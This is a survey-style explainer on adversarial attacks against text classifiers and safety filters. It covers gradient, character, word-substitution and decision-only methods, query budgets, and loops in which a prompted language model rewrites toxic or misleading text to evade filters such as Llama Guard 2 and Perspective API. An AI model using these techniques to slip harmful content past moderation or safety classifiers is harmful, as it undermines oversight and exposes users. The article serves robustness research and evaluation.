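# Language models as attackers of text classifiers and safety filters

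## What is an adversarial text example, and what can an attacker see?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, toxic or acceptable. Email providers and social media platforms use classifiers to decide which messages to block or send to a human moderator, and companies that run chatbots use them to catch harmful requests and answers. An adversarial text example is a text that has been reworded so that a classifier mislabels it, though its meaning to a human reader stays the same. For a long time people did the rewording by hand, or with programs that swapped single words or letters. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model used this way is called the attacker model, and the classifier it is used against is called the target classifier.

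Spammers were the first to attack text classifiers. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of such attacks, traces their evasion of spam filters back nearly twenty years. Tonni, Faustini and Dras note in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025) that people who write phishing emails or fake reviews also need text that gets past a filter and still looks plausible to its reader. Developers run the same attacks on their own classifiers to find weak points, and often add the altered texts to the training data. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) is a software library for this purpose, with ready-to-run versions of sixteen attacks from earlier research.

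Let f be a classifier and x a text with correct label y, which f classifies correctly, so f(x) = y. An adversarial example is a second text x′ that keeps the meaning of x and still has the correct label y, but for which f(x′) ≠ y. If the meaning and correct label could change, the task would be trivial, since a spammer can always get a message through by deleting the advertisement. To let a computer check that the text has not changed too much, *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) requires Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is a minimum that the experimenter picks. Validity is a stricter standard, which requires people to judge that x′ has kept the meaning and correct label of x.

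Morris and colleagues give a harmless example. A sentiment classifier labelled the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After an attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labelled it negative with 100% confidence.

Studies differ on which label changes count as a successful attack. In an untargeted attack, any change counts, and the loosest definition even includes a change from a wrong label to the right one. Someone evading moderation only wants flagged text to pass, so *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) also tests a targeted attack, which starts only from misinformation that the classifier has correctly flagged and tries to make it pass as credible.

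### Why text is harder to alter than an image

Research on adversarial examples for neural networks began with images. In 2013 researchers showed that a small, well-chosen change to an image could make a classifier give a different answer. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* illustrates this with a photograph of a pig, altered so that a classifier takes it for an airliner although a person cannot tell it from the original. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each number by an amount too small to see.

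Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts because words are discrete. No word is a thousandth of the way from "good" to "bad". This makes it harder to use the gradient, the usual mathematical tool, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the input would most increase the classifier's error. Przybyła and colleagues explain that in text this direction can lead to a point that corresponds to no real word, so the attacker has to use the nearest real one. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) also describes a sensitivity to tokenization, the step that cuts text into the word pieces a model works with. Changing a single letter can turn one familiar piece into several unfamiliar ones.

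Two different texts can always be told apart, so researchers have had to choose another standard of closeness. Some attacks aim to keep the text looking almost the same, changing it by only a typo or two. Others, such as synonym swaps and paraphrases, aim to preserve its meaning. TextAttack notes a concern that spellcheckers can undo many attacks of the first kind.

However, a small edit can change a text's meaning. Adding two letters turns "perfect" into "imperfect" and reverses the review. In a less obvious case, from tests by Przybyła and colleagues, an attack changed the first word of a political sentence from "Despite" to "Given". The classifier went from 94.76% confidence that the sentence contained propaganda to 54.65% confidence that it did not. The researchers count this as a good-quality example, but a careful reader might well say that the meaning had changed, because "despite"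 introduces an obstacle and "given" introduces a reason.

How well an attacker must hide changes to a text depends on the purpose of the attack. Someone posting an offensive comment may not mind if readers notice odd wording, as long as they still understand the insult. But a phishing email that looks machine-altered fails even if it reaches the inbox.

Because words are discrete, the attack is also a search problem. If a text has N words and each word has M possible substitutes, an attacker can build (M + 1)^N − 1 changed versions. A sentence of 20 words with 5 substitutes each has about 3.7 quadrillion such versions. The attacker cannot try them all, and how well they can choose among them depends on what the classifier returns.

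### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. The attacker can use the gradients to calculate which words contribute to the classifier's decision, and change those first. A company testing its own spam filter has this access, and so does anyone who downloads a public toxicity classifier that a forum uses.

All other attacks are black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees at most what the target returns for a given input. With score-based access, the target returns a probability or confidence score, with or without a label. One example is a public toxicity-scoring service, where anyone with an account can submit a comment and get back a number. The best known is Perspective API, which Hartmann et al. (2026) describe as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. According to its *Sunset Announcement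 and Transition Period*, the service will run only until December 31, 2026. Its operator updated the model from time to time without version numbers or notice, so two studies that attacked "Perspective" may have attacked different classifiers.

Scores are useful to an attacker because they show progress. Suppose a comment has a toxicity score of 0.95 and the service blocks everything above 0.5. A first substitution lowers the score to 0.80, and a second lowers it to 0.62. The service still blocks the comment, but the attacker knows that both changes helped and can build on them.

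With decision-only access, also called hard-label access, the attacker would have learned nothing from those two steps, because the answer changes only when the text crosses the threshold. A user of a forum that shows only the word "rejected" has this kind of access. Saxena considers this the realistic case for social media. Commercial language services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft returned confidence scores in 2020, but a platform that screens comments for toxicity has no reason to show its users a score and can easily hide it.

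One classifier can offer both kinds of access to different people. The Perspective plugin for Discourse, a forum program, gives the forum's operator score-based access by providing a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The operator also sets the threshold for action. A member who is writing a post gets little more than a decision, in the form of a notice asking whether they really want to publish it.

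Sometimes the attacker cannot query the classifier. A person who emails a company, for example, usually never learns whether the message went to the spam folder. Such an attacker can reword the text without feedback, but *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) found this mostly unsatisfactory with the methods of the time. The attacker can instead train or download a surrogate model, a classifier that the attacker controls, and attack it with unlimited queries. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), a survey, describes this as the general practice of attackers who know little about their target. This approach relies on transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made against one classifier also fools another. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives transferability its own heading in its taxonomy of evasion attacks, alongside white-box and black-box evasion.

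Real attackers do not always fit one of these levels. Przybyła and colleagues argue that white-box access to a platform's content filter is unrealistic, because platforms seldom publish their models and probably update them often. They also consider a pure black box too strict, because developers tend to reuse whichever design currently performs best, and an outsider can guess it. They test a setting they call grey-box, in which the attacker gets the score, a general description of the model's architecture, and the training data. A forum member who sees only "rejected" has none of these, so results from this setting probably overstate what such a person could do.

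### The classifiers under attack

Most published experiments attack a fine-tuned model of the BERT type. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. A developer turns it into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples, such as the 60,235 news articles that Przybyła and colleagues used to train a detector of hyperpartisan news. The resulting classifier does one task and returns a probability for each label. The same procedure works with larger models, and the researchers also fine-tuned two versions of Google's Gemma, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Some attacks were up to 27% more successful on Gemma than on BERT, even though Gemma is larger.

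A developer can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose language model to classify text by describing the labels and asking for one of them. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two models from 2024, used this way on four sensitive classification tasks. A prompted model answers in words, so an attacker using an ordinary chat window normally has decision-only access.

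A safety filter blocks or flags harmful text, either on a platform or at the input and output of a language model. It may be a small fine-tuned network or a language model trained for the purpose, such as Meta's Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, studied both kinds, using toxicity classifiers built on BERT and its relative RoBERTa as well as Llama Guard 2. They report that adversarial changes can push state-of-the-art toxicity classifiers to near-zero accuracy on the attacked texts. The same classifiers may work well on ordinary text, so a developer who tests only on ordinary text will not notice the problem.

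### How researchers measure an attack

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds a version that the target misclassifies. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 180 of 200 texts, a starting accuracy of 90%. The attack skips the other 20, which the classifier already gets wrong, and finds a successful rewording for 90 of the 180. The attack success rate is 90/180, or 50%.

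Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the classifier labelled correctly at the start and still labels correctly when attacked. Here that is 90 out of 200, or 45%. The two figures are linked:

accuracy under attack = starting accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) = 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45

Some papers report the accuracy drop instead. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, defines it as the average over all N texts of I[f(x) = y] − I[f(x′) = y], where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In the example, the drop is (180 − 90)/200, or 45 percentage points. Saxena calls this drop the "attack success rate", so the same attack would score 45% in Saxena's paper and 50% in most others.

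The gap between the attack success rate and the drop in accuracy can be wider with real data. TextAttack reports a run on 200 film reviews in which the classifier, a small neural network, initially got 157 right and the attack flipped 128 of those. The attack success rate was 128/157, or 81.5%, while accuracy fell 64 points, from 78.5% to 14.5%. The attack changed 15.5% of the words on average, or about three words in a review of nineteen, and needed 32.7 queries for each success.

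The number of queries matters as much as the success rate. A query budget is the number of times the attacker may submit a text to the target for one example. Zang and colleagues cite as impractical an attack that needed more than 2,000 queries on average. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) sets the budget at 50, because social media platforms let a user submit an estimated 10 to 100 posts a day. At 50 posts a day, an attack of 2,000 queries would take forty days per example. The estimate of daily posts is rough, since platforms do not disclose their limits and the researchers took it from the help pages of posting tools, but it gives the right order of magnitude for one person with one account.

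The remaining measures describe how much the text has changed. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. To get a similarity between 0 and 1, Przybyła and colleagues divide the distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in "perfect performance by the actor" takes 6 edits and gives a similarity of 0.82. Replacing it with "imperfect" takes only 2 edits and gives 0.94, although it reverses the meaning. Edit distance is therefore a bad guide to whether a synonym fits, though it is a fair guide to whether a reader will spot a typo.

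Embedding-based similarity is meant to measure how close two texts are in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Most attacks that use this measure discard any rewording that scores below a fixed threshold, but there is no agreed value for the threshold. Among the attacks that Morris and colleagues packaged, one requires a cosine similarity of about 0.94 and another requires only 0.2. The second can choose from far more rewordings, which may largely explain any higher success rate.

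BODEGA, a benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues, grades each successful example by its closeness to the original instead of applying a threshold. It multiplies three numbers: 1 or 0 for whether the label flipped, a learned score for similarity of meaning, and the character similarity described above. A rewording that flips the label and scores 0.9 for meaning and 0.8 for characters gets 0.72, and one that leaves the label unchanged gets 0. The grade is reliable only if the similarity scores are, and Przybyła and colleagues report that automatic similarity measures agreed poorly with human judges in an earlier shared task on misinformation.

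## How did attacks work before language models wrote them?

An attack program has to choose which parts of a text to change and what to replace them with. Before researchers used language models as attackers, their programs made both choices using the target's gradients or by trial and error, where each trial took one query to the target.

### Gradient-based attacks

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient to find the single swap in a text that would raise the classifier's loss most. The loss is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls.

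A neural classifier first converts each token, which may be a character, a word or a piece of a word, into an embedding. Let e_a be the embedding of the token a that now stands at position i, e_b the embedding of a possible replacement b, and ∇L the gradient of the loss at position i's embedding. The estimated change in the loss from replacing a with b is

(e_b − e_a) · ∇L

The difference e_b − e_a is the step from one embedding to the other, and the gradient gives how fast the loss rises in each direction. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, ∇L = (0.5, −2.0), and the current word's embedding is (1.0, 0.2). A replacement at (0.8, −0.3) is a step of (−0.2, −0.5), so the estimated change in loss is (−0.2 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × −2.0) = 0.9. A replacement at (1.5, 0.4) gives −0.15, so it would probably make the classifier more accurate. The program calculates this estimate for every token in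 the vocabulary at every position and picks the replacement with the highest estimate. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the formula with one-hot vectors, which are lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the token, but the result is the same.

With an alphabet of 70 characters, a text of 200 characters has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character swaps, and testing them all exactly would mean running the classifier on each one. HotFlip instead estimates the effect of all 13,800 by running the classifier once forwards to get the loss and once backwards to get the gradient. The estimates can be wrong, because a gradient describes the loss only close to the current text and a swap is a jump to a different token. HotFlip limits the error by recalculating the gradient after every swap. It also uses a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts and continues from the best of them.

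Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a news-topic classifier that processed text character by character. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when they counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. When they accepted errors at 50% confidence, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" in a report on Soweto's 100th birthday changed the classifier's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

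Attacks that swapped whole words were harder. To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also didn't replace stop words such as "the". Under these limits, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 film-review sentences, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. *OutFlip* (2021) used this word-swapping method, with similar limits, to generate sample requests that a chatbot should recognise as outside its subject.

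HotFlip commits to one real token at a time. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoided this with an attack called GBDA, which optimises a probability for every token at every position. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the program keeps a table of n × V numbers and converts each row into probabilities that add up to 1. It then gives the target a blend of embeddings at each position, weighted by those probabilities:

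e(π_i) = Σ_j π_ij e(j)

Here π_ij is the probability of token j at position i, and e(j) is that token's embedding. If "good" has probability 0.7 and "fine" has 0.3, the target receives 0.7 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "fine". No word has this embedding, but the target can still process it, and the blend changes smoothly as the probabilities change. The attacker can therefore use gradient descent, the standard method for lowering a number in many small steps, as attackers do with images.

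The blends must eventually become real words. GBDA adds random noise to the table and uses a formula called the Gumbel-softmax, whose temperature setting controls how close each blend is to a single token. The program then adjusts the table to lower the sum of three quantities:

- a margin loss, which reaches zero once a wrong label outscores the correct one by a set amount
- a fluency penalty, which is high when a language model finds the sequence of words improbable
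- a similarity penalty, which is high when the new text's embeddings are far from the original's.

The program then draws real texts from the probabilities and tests each on the target until the target mislabels one or the program reaches a maximum number of draws.

GBDA lowered the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%, and that of a BERT classifier of long film reviews from 93.0% to 3.0%. It also worked on classifiers built from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, lowering accuracy on news from 94.8% to 6.6%. *SPARTA* (2025) still uses GBDA as its white-box comparison, but notes that the attack only replaces tokens and that adapting it to insert or delete them is not simple. An attack that only replaces tokens can't make most of the changes a human editor makes, such as splitting a sentence or moving a clause.

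Both attacks need the target's weights and gradients. An attacker without them could still run GBDA on a surrogate model and rely on the resulting text to fool the target too, which would only have to return a label.

### Changing characters

Character-level attacks change spelling instead of word choice. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined their classifier's internal representations of words to see why small typos had such large effects. When they changed "local" to "loral", the words with the most similar representations were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the five nearest. The typo had in effect given the classifier a different word, though a person could still recognize the original.

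Other researchers found character changes without gradients. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which adding spaces or dots between letters drastically changed Perspective API's toxicity score. DeepWordBug (2018) uses the target's scores to guide its character edits, and TextBugger (2018) mixes character edits with word replacements. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) uses gradients again, applying the Gumbel-softmax to pieces of words and penalizing large changes to a word's appearance or length.

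Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, combined typos with synonyms in a genetic search. The program keeps a population of 64 altered texts and selects those that shift the target's scores most while staying close to the original. It then splices pairs of them together and adds new random changes, repeating the process for up to 60 generations. Averaged across three classifiers that predate BERT, the attack succeeded on 65.67% of short film reviews and 36.45% of long ones. That was about one and a half times DeepWordBug's rate on short reviews and twice its rate on long ones. The search needs score-based access, and a full run would take thousands of queries because the target has to score every new text.

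### TextFooler and word substitution

The best-known word-substitution attack is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed for score-based access. It works as follows:

1. Submit the original text and record the target's score for the correct label.
2. Delete one word, submit the shortened text, and record how far the score falls. Put the word back and repeat for every other word. If a deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score to that word's total.
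3. Sort the words from the largest drop to the smallest, and remove stop words from the list.
4. Take the top word and find up to 50 synonyms, defined as words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.
5. Discard any synonym that is a different part of speech. Put each of the others into the text and discard it if the text's similarity score falls below a threshold.
6. Submit the versions that remain. If any of them changes the label, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the score most, if any does, and return to step 4 with the next word.

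Suppose a classifier gives "The acting is superb" a positive score of 0.96. Removing "superb" lowers the score by 0.41, to 0.55, while removing "acting" lowers it by only 0.02, to 0.94, so the attack targets "superb" first.

The part-of-speech filter protects the grammar, and the similarity threshold is meant to protect the meaning. In their explanation of the threshold, Jin and colleagues compare each new version with the original text, but in their pseudocode they compare it with the partly altered text from the previous step. If an attack followed the pseudocode, the text could lose a little meaning with each swap and still pass every check.

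Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 texts from each of five classification datasets. The table gives the results for a BERT classifier with 110 million parameters.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News, news topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
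| Yelp, business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB, long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

These results correspond to attack success rates of 80% to 93%. Jin and colleagues write in their introduction that the attack brings almost all targets below 10% accuracy. BERT's accuracy fell below 10% on only one of the five datasets, but that of the two older types of network mostly fell below 5%.

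TextFooler had less information about the target than HotFlip's word version but did much better, perhaps partly because it accepted looser synonyms (a minimum similarity of 0.7 instead of 0.8) and could swap as many words as necessary. On AG News it replaced more than a fifth of the words, and the altered texts had an average similarity of only 0.57 to the originals. Some of those texts had probably changed meaning, and Guo and colleagues cite a re-evaluation that found frequent errors of grammar and meaning in substitutions of this kind.

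### Replacements from a masked language model

TextFooler looks up synonyms for a word without regard to the sentence around it. "Bright" can mean clever or full of light, and a fixed list of its synonyms includes words for both meanings. Three later attacks, BERT-Attack and BAE (both 2020) and CLARE (2021), take their replacements from a masked language model instead. A masked language model, such as BERT, learns by predicting hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. If the attacker hides "bright" in "a bright student", the model will probably predict words that can describe a student.

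Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, say the three attacks use better substitutes and a wider range of edits. The gain in success was small on AG News, the one dataset with figures at hand for both BERT-Attack and TextFooler. Guo and colleagues report that BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%, while TextFooler had lowered it to 12.5%.

A replacement word can fit a sentence but change its meaning. In "the food was good", "bad" fits as well as "tasty", so the attack needs a separate similarity check. Rare words cause another problem, because BERT splits them into several pieces. If the model proposes 10 candidates for each piece of a three-piece word, the attack must sort through 1,000 combinations.

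In these attacks, the attacker's program used a language model only to suggest words. Guo and colleagues point out that the program still has to change tokens one after another in an arbitrary order. The masked model fills each gap without information about which label the attacker wants to avoid or what the program will change next. It can't, for example, restructure a sentence so that a suspicious phrase is no longer needed.

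### The cost in queries

For an attack like TextFooler, the number of queries is roughly

Q = 1 + n + c

where n is the number of words in the text and c is the number of altered versions that the attack submits after the ranking. The 1 is for the original text. Ranking the words of a 700-word article therefore takes about 700 queries. With the budget of 50 that Przybyła, McGill and Saggion set for attacks on misinformation detectors, the attacker runs out after deleting 49 words, before replacing any. At 50 posts a day the ranking alone would take two weeks.

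Most of the queries come after the ranking. On the 20-word film reviews, TextFooler used 166 queries on average, about 21 for the original text and the deletions and the other 145 for testing replacements, although it changed only three or four words per review. On the 885-word news articles, it needed 4,403 queries per article, which would take 88 days at 50 queries a day. Skipping the ranking would not solve the problem, because testing 50 synonyms for a single word can use up the day's queries.

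Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, measured how often attacks succeed when the number of queries is limited. They attacked BERT with TextFooler on 500 texts per dataset. On short film reviews, TextFooler succeeded 73.2% of the time with a limit of 150 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 13.7% with 50. TextBugger did better at the lowest limit, succeeding 32.6% of the time.

### Attacks that see only the label

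With decision-only access, the deletion test seldom works because deleting one word rarely changes the label. Saxena's TextDecepter replaces the missing scores with tests on parts of the text. Suppose a negative review has five sentences, and the classifier separately labels three of them negative and two positive. The program joins the two positive sentences and adds negative ones until the classifier labels the combination negative. This combination is probably close to the boundary between the two labels, so a synonym that doesn't change the label of the whole review may still change the label of the combination. The program keeps that synonym as a sign of progress.

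This method assumes that the effects of sentences add up, which is only roughly true of a neural network. Still, BERT's accuracy on long film reviews fell to 30.9% with the combinations and only to 63.2% without them. Across the experiments, TextDecepter succeeded on 49% to 81% of the texts that the target had labelled correctly. It needed 107 to 190 queries for a 20-word review and 1,230 to 1,918 for a 215-word one. It also lowered the accuracy of Google's commercial language service on short reviews from 76.4% to 16.6%.

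Later decision-only attacks mostly work in the opposite direction. They first replace random words with synonyms until the label changes, which usually damages the text badly, and then repair it. At each step the program submits a slightly better version and checks whether the target still gets it wrong. A label is enough to answer that question. The attacks differ in how they choose the repairs:

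- HLA (2021), also called HLBB, uses a genetic search, which needs many queries to maintain its population of texts.
- TextHoaxer (2022) and LeapAttack (2023) estimate a gradient from the labels they receive, and use it to choose better words.
- HQA-Attack (2024) puts back original words where it can. It then tests one synonym at a position to judge which others are worth trying, so that it doesn't have to submit the whole list.

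Guo, Zhong and colleagues argue that these attacks search too narrowly because they settle on each word change before moving to the next. Their own attack, LBA, can return to any word it changed at the start. It proposes a random synonym at one of those positions, then calculates a probability of accepting it from the estimated quality of the new text and a record of which positions have appeared most often in successful versions. LBA queries the target only if it accepts the proposal, so it can reject poor candidates without using a query.

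The researchers gave LBA, the other decision-only attacks and TextFooler the same budgets. The table shows the results against BERT at the lowest and highest budgets for each dataset.

| Dataset | Query budget | Success, TextFooler (sees scores) | Success, decision-only attacks | Words changed by TextFooler | Words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 11.4% | 14.0% |
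| MR | 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% | 14.9% | 12.1% |
| AG News | 100 | 16.1% | 78.0% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| AG News | 300 | 55.9% | 87.7% | 14.4% | 12.7% |
| Yelp | 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% | 7.7% | 8.2% |
| Yelp | 600 | 80.1% | 99.6% | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| IMDB | 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 75.0% | 93.3% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

Surprisingly, attacks with less information succeed more often. This is probably because they start with random replacement, which can change many words at once and has no similarity threshold to meet, while TextFooler uses its first queries on deletions. All the decision-only attacks in this test use the same random start, so they have the same success rate. LBA's advantage is the quality of its results. On short reviews at 50 queries, it changed 14.0% of the words, compared with 21.6% to 31.0% for the other decision-only attacks.

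The 90.7% figure calls for some caution because, in a test at 100 queries, volunteers gave the original label to only 70.4% of LBA's altered short reviews. The table also doesn't settle the case of the 700-word article, since its longest texts averaged 215 words and the lowest budget for them was 400 queries, eight times what a single account might manage in a day.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues also attacked language models prompted to classify. On short movie reviews, with 50 queries each, the decision-only attacks succeeded on 89.6% of texts with Llama-2-7B-chat, 96.6% with Vicuna-7B and 71.7% with a model from the GPT-4o family dated March 2025. On Yelp reviews, with 200 queries each, the rates were 63.1%, 74.7% and 50.7%. LBA had to change about a fifth of the words to fool the GPT-4o model. All three models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current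 systems.

OASIS, by Chen and colleagues, runs three existing decision-only attacks in sequence. If the first fails on a text, the next starts again from the original with the remaining queries. Different attacks succeed on different texts, so the three best individual attacks may not form the best sequence. Chen and colleagues used a genetic search on 100 short film reviews to choose among the 210 possible sequences of three attacks from a pool of seven. They settled on HQA-Attack, VIWHard and TextHacker, and used that sequence on every other dataset and target.

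With 1,000 queries per text, OASIS succeeded on 36.8% to 89.3% of texts, depending on the dataset and classifier. Against Qwen2.5, a language model that Alibaba released in 2024, it succeeded on 40.1% to 60.4% of texts when the model classified from a prompt and on 41.2% to 64.2% after fine-tuning. OASIS sometimes barely outperformed the best single attack. On AG News with the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, it succeeded on 41.2% of texts, compared with 40.4% for HQA-Attack alone.

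Chen and colleagues tested OASIS under stricter rules than those used for LBA, so its much lower success rates can't be compared directly with LBA's. They rejected any text with more than 10% of its words changed or a similarity score below 0.9, which ruled out any change to a text of fewer than ten words. HQA-Attack was tested under both sets of rules. In the LBA experiments, which had no such limits, it fooled BERT on 87.7% of AG News texts with 300 queries. Under the OASIS rules, it fooled DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on only 32.5%, even with 1,000 queries. The targets differ, but the limit on changes probably explains most of the gap, since HQA-Attack changed an average of 14.9% of the words in its successful texts in the LBA experiments.

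### Paraphrasing whole sentences

Some earlier attacks rewrote whole sentences. In *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, Moraffah and Liu (2024) compare five of them, including two versions of the same method, with their own attack, S2B2. SCPN (2018) and SynPG (2021) use neural networks to paraphrase a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical pattern, without any feedback from the target. A decision-only attack from 2017 uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other, to vary a sentence until the label changes. MAYA (2021) generates paraphrases and tests them on the target, and its score-based version picks the one for which the target assigns the lowest probability to the correct label.

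S2B2 also needs scores, but it uses them to guide how it writes new sentences. It relies on an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and another (the decoder) turns the list back into a sentence. A small change to the numbers tends to produce a sentence with a similar meaning but a different structure. In each round, the attack makes 20 random changes, submits the resulting sentences to the target, and moves the numbers in the direction that lowers the correct label's score. It runs for up to 50 rounds, for a maximum of 1,000 queries.

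The table gives the attack success rates against BERT.

| Attack | Feedback from target | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | none | 63.4% | 38.2% | 48.2% |
| SynPG | none | 66.8% | 35.1% | 45.1% |
| Adversarial network | label | 70.2% | 44.6% | 38.6% |
| MAYA | label | 71.3% | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| MAYA | score | 75.2% | 54.7% | 52.8% |
| S2B2 | score | 81.2% | 62.2% | 66.9% |

More feedback generally helped, but the blind attacks did well for methods that learn nothing from the target. Their success may be overstated, because their paraphrases were often far from the original text. On AG News, SCPN's paraphrases had an average similarity to the original of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for S2B2. Moraffah and Liu note that a fixed grammatical pattern can turn a statement into a question, which may change its meaning.

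S2B2's decoder is GPT-2, so a language model does write the adversarial sentence. But the attacker can steer it only by adjusting a list of numbers, and can't instruct it to keep certain facts or use a certain tone. The attacker also has to fine-tune the autoencoder on the dataset's training texts, which someone outside the company running a content filter would not normally have.

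## How does a prompted language model produce an adversarial rewrite?

Language models follow written instructions, so an attacker can ask one to reword a text instead of programming a search through lists of synonyms. Researchers usually connect the attacker model to the target classifier in a loop:

1. Submit the original text to the target. If the target already mislabels it, skip it.
2. Give the attacker model the text, with instructions to change the target's answer and keep the meaning. The model writes a candidate.
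3. Measure the candidate's similarity to the original.
4. Submit the candidate to the target.
5. If the target mislabels the candidate and the similarity is high enough, stop and record a success.
6. Otherwise, add the candidate and its results to the prompt and ask for another. After a fixed number of rounds, stop and record a failure.

In symbols, round t of the attack draws a candidate

x_t ~ A(I, x, H_{t−1})

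where A is the attacker model, I the instructions, x the original text, and H_{t−1} the record of earlier candidates and their results. The symbol ~ means that the model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different candidates.

The attacker model's weights don't change between rounds, so it can use earlier attempts only by reading the record of them in its prompt. *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Struppek, Le and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mild insult that has a hate score of 0.78. The model's first candidate contains two misspellings and scores 0.75. The next prompt lists both versions with their scores, and the model alters one more letter, which lowers the score to 0.61. This process would continue until the score fell below 0.5.

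The loop queries the target once per round, regardless of the text's length, whereas TextFooler's word ranking queries it once per word. The loop also requires calls to the attacker model, but the target's owner can't see or limit those calls.

An attacker can save queries by submitting only the candidates that are similar enough to the original text. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) instead submits every candidate, although it allows only ten queries per text. A candidate that differs too much from the original can't count as a success, but the target's answer still gives some information about what would change the label. The attack also uses a second model, which revises the instructions of the model that writes the candidates after each failure.

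Some attacks use only part of the loop. In the simplest designs, the language model only suggests synonyms, and an older search program carries out the other steps. In the most elaborate designs, the model also infers why the target produced its output and plans the rewrite.

### Supplying synonyms to an older attack

A simple way to update an attack like TextFooler is to ask a language model for the synonyms. *Adversarial attacks on language models* (2023) describes three versions, which take synonyms from ChatGPT and then correct their grammatical form to fit the sentence. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares a similar attack, LLM-Attack, with two earlier ones.

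LLM-Attack needs score-based access. It ranks words by importance much as TextFooler does, but hides each word instead of deleting it. It then works through the most important words, up to 40% of the text. For each word, it gives the current text to ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese language model, and asks for 15 synonyms that fit. It filters these by part of speech and word embedding, as TextFooler does, and discards any that lower the text's similarity score below 0.9. It leaves names and pronouns alone because earlier attacks often damaged the text by changing them.

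Wang and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on 500 texts from each of three datasets. They ran TextFooler and BAE first with their original settings and then with LLM-Attack's limits on what may change. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original settings | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| BAE, original settings | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
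| TextFooler, same limits as LLM-Attack | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, same limits as LLM-Attack | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

The limits mattered far more than the source of the synonyms. Under equal limits, LLM-Attack beat BAE, whose synonyms come from the older BERT model, but it succeeded less often than TextFooler on all three datasets.

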